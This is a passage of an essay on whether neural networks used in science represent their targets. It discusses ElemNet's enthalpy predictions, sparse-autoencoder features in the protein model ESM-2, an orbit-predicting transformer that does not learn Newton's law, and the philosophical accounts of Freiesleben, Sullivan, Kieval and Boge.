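Sodium gives up one electron and oxygen takes two, so x is 2/3, as in Na₂O. Aluminum gives up three, so x is 2/5 when it combines with oxygen, as in Al₂O₃.

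The researchers used a later version of ElemNet to predict enthalpy for every pair of its 86 elements at 19 proportions from 5% to 95%, a total of 69,445 predictions. For pairs in which one element usually gives up electrons and the other usually takes them, they compared the proportion with the lowest predicted enthalpy to the one that valency implies. For alkali metals such as sodium combined with halogens such as chlorine, the lowest predicted enthalpy was at or near the expected 50%.

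ElemNet did worst on compounds that combine boron-group and nitrogen-group elements. It predicted a positive enthalpy for boron phosphide (BP), although newer data puts the value at −0.524 electron volts per atom. Its training data had only 54 compounds that combine these two groups, including BP₃ and B₃P, which both have positive enthalpies, but not BP.

ElemNet's predictions are often consistent with valency, although nobody has found a part of the network that represents it. Some of this could be memorization, since the training data probably included compounds as common as table salt. Memorization doesn't explain the titanium and oxygen test, because the training data contained no compound of the two, yet ElemNet correctly predicted a stable one near TiO₂. The two conventional models did too, but they also predicted stable compounds near pure oxygen that don't exist.

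The best evidence that ElemNet has learned some chemistry comes from its predictions, and the next best comes from a whole layer. This favors the view that the model represents its target as a whole, but it doesn't rule out readable units, because neither study looked for them.

### Units and learned features in a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 is a language model trained on these chains instead of on sentences. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared single units in a small version of ESM-2 with 433 concepts, such as types of binding site. The concepts came from annotations in Swiss-Prot, a database that records what different stretches of a protein do. They also trained sparse autoencoders and compared the learned features with the same concepts.

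| | Units | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Number in each layer | 320 | over 10,000 |
| Most in any layer that clearly matched a concept | 46 | 2,548 |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

These counts make the difference between units and features look larger than it is. There are more than 30 times as many features as units, so features have many more chances to match a concept. As a share, 14% of units matched a concept in the best layer, compared with about a quarter of features. But having many features doesn't by itself produce matches. When the researchers shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained autoencoders on the result, hundreds of features responded to single amino acids, but none matched a biological concept.

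The comparison may also underestimate units. Simon and Zou took them from the embeddings that ESM-2 passes from layer to layer, where no activation function acts on each unit separately. Using units inside the feed-forward blocks, with which Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits, might raise the count above 46.

A unit or feature counted as a match if its F1 score for a concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins:

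F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the feature's activations that fall within the concept. Recall, R, is the share of the concept where the feature is active. A feature with precision and recall both at 0.6 would pass, even though 40% of its activations fall outside the concept.

The way recall is counted also greatly affects a feature's score. One feature is active at just two positions in a type of domain (a working section of a protein) that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but counted by amino acid, its recall is only 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou counted domains instead. The feature finds every domain in the test set, so its recall and F1 are both 1. Counting domains is a sensible way to find features that are useful for spotting them, but it doesn't settle whether the feature represents the domain or something about those two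 positions.

In another case, the label is too narrow for two of the features it was given to. Three features matched a concept for one family of barrel-shaped proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to that family. The other two respond to barrel shapes more generally and got the narrower label because it was the closest match.

Even so, of the three cases, this one best supports reading a scientific model part by part. Biologists made the annotations without using the network, and many of the network's parts correspond to them. However, most of those parts are directions, and the units cover only 15 concepts.

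It is also unclear which part of the target the features match. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns preserved by evolution, rather than the physics of protein folding. A feature that matches binding sites could therefore be detecting the sequences that usually occur there, rather than the sites themselves. Testing the feature on an artificial protein whose working binding site has an unfamiliar sequence would distinguish between these two explanations.

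### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the shape with a force:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation.

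The researchers simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws, leaving out the planets' weak pull on each other. They recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small new dataset) to output the force on a planet at each point of its path.

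If the network had been using forces to predict positions, a little extra training should have been enough to make it output them accurately, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity that the predictions implied. The resulting formula looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the data they used.

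Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Any learner that sees a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make. The probe fine-tunes the network on many small invented tasks and checks whether the network's guesses depend on the state of the target.

The board game Othello is a simple example, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a few labeled games, and had it label others. They calculated two scores:

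- **Respecting state:** how often two games with the same board get the same label from the network.
- **Distinguishing state:** how often two games with different boards get different labels.

A network that labels every game 1 has a perfect first score and a second score of 0, so both are necessary.

For orbits, where the state is continuous, the researchers compared the network's outputs with those of an ideal learner given the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. The network showed little bias toward Newtonian mechanics. In Othello, the networks' outputs depended more on which moves were legal next than on the board itself. A network can predict the next move from the legal moves alone, and different boards can allow the same moves.

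This test suits the fine-grained view better than training a separate classifier on the activations, because a classifier's success wouldn't show which of several descriptions of the state the network uses. But the test doesn't examine the network's internals, so it could in principle miss a part that encodes force if fine-tuning doesn't use that part. A network that shows no sign of Newtonian mechanics could also still encode the shapes of orbits and predict from those, as Kepler did.

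A network can therefore predict accurately without encoding the law behind its target. This network did not encode the law, even though training on data generated directly from it should have given it the best chance of doing so.

### Putting questions to the whole model

Freiesleben and colleagues think that scientists should stop looking for meanings in the parts. They call a model elementwise representational if all its variables, relations and parameters stand for something in the target. Their example is a fictional researcher, Laura, who uses real data from Portuguese schools to study how language skills relate to mathematical skills. Grades run from 0 to 20, and she begins with a linear model:

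math grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Laura can read her answer directly from the model. A student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55 has a predicted math grade of 10.46. Each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91.

Laura then trains a three-layer network on all the information about the students, including their age and their parents' education. The mean squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error falls from about 4 grade points to 3. Part of that improvement must come from the extra information, since the linear model had only one input. But she can no longer read an answer from the individual weights, because a large weight in the first layer might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

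Freiesleben and colleagues propose starting with a question about the students and working out how to answer it with the whole model. Laura wants to know the average math grade of students with a given Portuguese grade. She can run the data for all students with that grade through the network and average the predictions. If three students have 14 in Portuguese and the network predicts math grades of 11, 13 and 15, her answer is 13. Since few students have any one grade, she also adds copies of the data with the Portuguese grades shifted by up to three points.

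The resulting curve shows a strong relationship between Portuguese and math grades for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range there are few students and the confidence intervals are wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, which would have turned out differently with other training data. The intervals also assume that the training method would be right on average over many datasets, which nobody can test. The curve doesn't show whether better Portuguese causes better math.

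This approach avoids Duede's worry about retraining. Laura gets nearly the same answer from two networks with completely different units if their predictions are nearly the same. If the time steps are short, a researcher can also estimate a planet's acceleration from three predicted positions in a row by adding the first and last and subtracting twice the middle one. Positions of 0, 10 and 19 give −1, so the planet is slowing down. Multiplying by its mass gives the force. The network doesn't need a part that stands for force, because the researcher supplies the physics. But small errors in the predictions matter a lot. If the network predicts 19.5 instead of 19, the estimate is half as large.

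Freiesleben and colleagues go too far when they conclude that analyzing single parts is hopeless. They argue that networks which don't enforce elementwise representation will rely on distributed codes, and that some training methods discourage such representation. One is dropout, which ElemNet used after four of its layers. It switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. This is a good reason to doubt that every part of a network has a meaning. But a model fails their definition of elementwise representation if even one weight has no counterpart in the target, so it could fail and still have many readable parts. ESM-2, for example, has some readable units and many more readable directions.

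### Toy models and translation keys

Sullivan also thinks that a network can represent its target even if its smallest parts don't, and compares networks to toy models such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a checkerboard on which two kinds of pieces move to be near their own kind. Even a weak preference leads to a segregated board. No real city is like this, since moving costs money and institutions discriminate. But the model supports the cautious conclusion that weak preferences make real cities susceptible to segregation.

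On this view, a model represents its target if some key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. The model doesn't have to resemble the target. A color negative of a photograph supports the same conclusions about a person's appearance as the original, as long as the viewer knows to invert the colors.

For a network that detects skin cancer in photographs, Sullivan describes a key with two steps. First, an interpretability method identifies the features that contributed most to a decision, such as differences in pigment. Then the researcher translates those features into a claim about skin, for example that differences in pigment may indicate cancer. Without further evidence, the claim is only what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how things could work. Sullivan thinks most networks in science provide only how-possibly explanations until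 outside evidence connects them to their targets.

The orbit network shows why the key has to be specific to a question. A simple key from its outputs to the positions of planets gives true claims, but the obvious key from its fine-tuned outputs to forces gives false ones. So on Sullivan's view the network represents where planets go without representing gravity, which seems right. But no one could have learned which keys work from the network's accuracy alone.

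### Theory built into the architecture

Kieval replies that toy models come with a practice that ordinary networks lack. People who use Schelling's model divide it into parts and agree on what each part stands for, with a square representing a home and a piece representing a household. They learn about cities by reasoning with those parts, whereas people who use a network usually just read its prediction.

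Kieval uses an existing account of when scientists are entitled to draw conclusions about a target from a model. They must derive the conclusion from the model, interpret the model's elements in light of what they know about the target, and show that this interpretation bears on their question. Their measurements must also be sound, and no facts may undermine the conclusion. Generic networks can meet most of these conditions but not the second, because nobody interprets their elements. Without that condition, almost anything that produces conclusions about a target would count as representing it.

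Kieval's solution is to build theory into the network's design, as in AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its design requires the estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, as distances in any real arrangement in space do. If amino acid A is 5 units from B, and B is 4 units from C, then A can be at most 9 units from C. Kieval calls such design choices indirect characterization, and treats any confidence they give in the network as open to revision.

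The orbit network fits Kieval's argument best. It had a generic design and learned to predict without learning the underlying mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which Kieval cites, argues that inductive biases guide the world models that transformers learn. If so, a different design might have led to a different result.

The other two cases fit less well. ElemNet's layers are completely generic, but its success with titanium and oxygen gives chemists a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its design. Simon and Zou matched parts of ESM-2 with features of proteins after the model was trained, which supplied what Kieval says is missing. Kieval's doubt that interpretability methods can teach scientists about the target is fair for many such methods, but less so for this one, because it uses Swiss-Prot's annotations, which describe proteins.

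Theory-based design also doesn't help much in interpreting single units. The triangle inequality rules out impossible protein shapes, but it doesn't determine what any unit in AlphaFold2 represents.

### From known annotations to unknown ones

The philosopher Florian Boge, whose doubts about networks Sullivan tries to answer, separates two kinds of opacity. We may not know how a network learned, meaning how training changed its weights and led to good predictions. We may also not know what it learned, meaning which features of the data its predictions depend on. We can make progress on one without making progress on the other. Wang and colleagues found that ElemNet often respects valency without learning anything about how the weights achieve this. A record of every change to the weights during training would not by itself show that valency mattered.

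Boge is most concerned about networks that learn something new to science. Scientists can recognize what a network has learned much more easily when they already have a concept for it, as they usually do in the successful examples.

ESM-2 may represent many aspects of biology that are still unknown, because Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the learned features. Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe features using 40 example proteins for each, and then tested how well the descriptions predicted the features' activity in other proteins. A good description of an unlabeled feature does not necessarily reveal unknown biology, even though many other features match known biology.

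This argument doesn't establish how many of the convincing descriptions are right. Suppose that 1,000 features have no label and that 100 of them stand for real biology that nobody has described. The describer finds a convincing description for 90% of those 100 and for 30% of the other 900. That makes 90 convincing descriptions of real biology and 270 of something else, so only a quarter of the convincing descriptions are right. Known annotations can help estimate the 90%, because they show how often the method recovers contents that are there. They don't help estimate the 30% or the number of unlabeled features that stand for anything. Running the same describer on a network with shuffled weights could help estimate the 30%.

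Even the 90% is hard to estimate from this study, because Claude also received information from Swiss-Prot. A fairer test would hide some known concepts from Claude and check whether it could rediscover them. However, Claude's training data may have included those concepts, which would make the test too easy.

Unlabeled features can still respond to things biologists already know about. One group of features with no Swiss-Prot label responds to glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. The group was unlabeled only because none of the 433 concepts matched it.

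*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that imperfect explanations of a model can still contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers test them as hypotheses. Known annotations are most useful for this when a feature represents something familiar and only the example is new. Suppose a feature is active in 100 proteins, and 95 of them are labeled as having a certain binding site. Each of the other five is either a mistake by the network or a gap in the database. Simon and Zou propose using features in this way to fill in missing annotations. Biologists can check each of the five by testing in the laboratory whether the protein binds the molecule.
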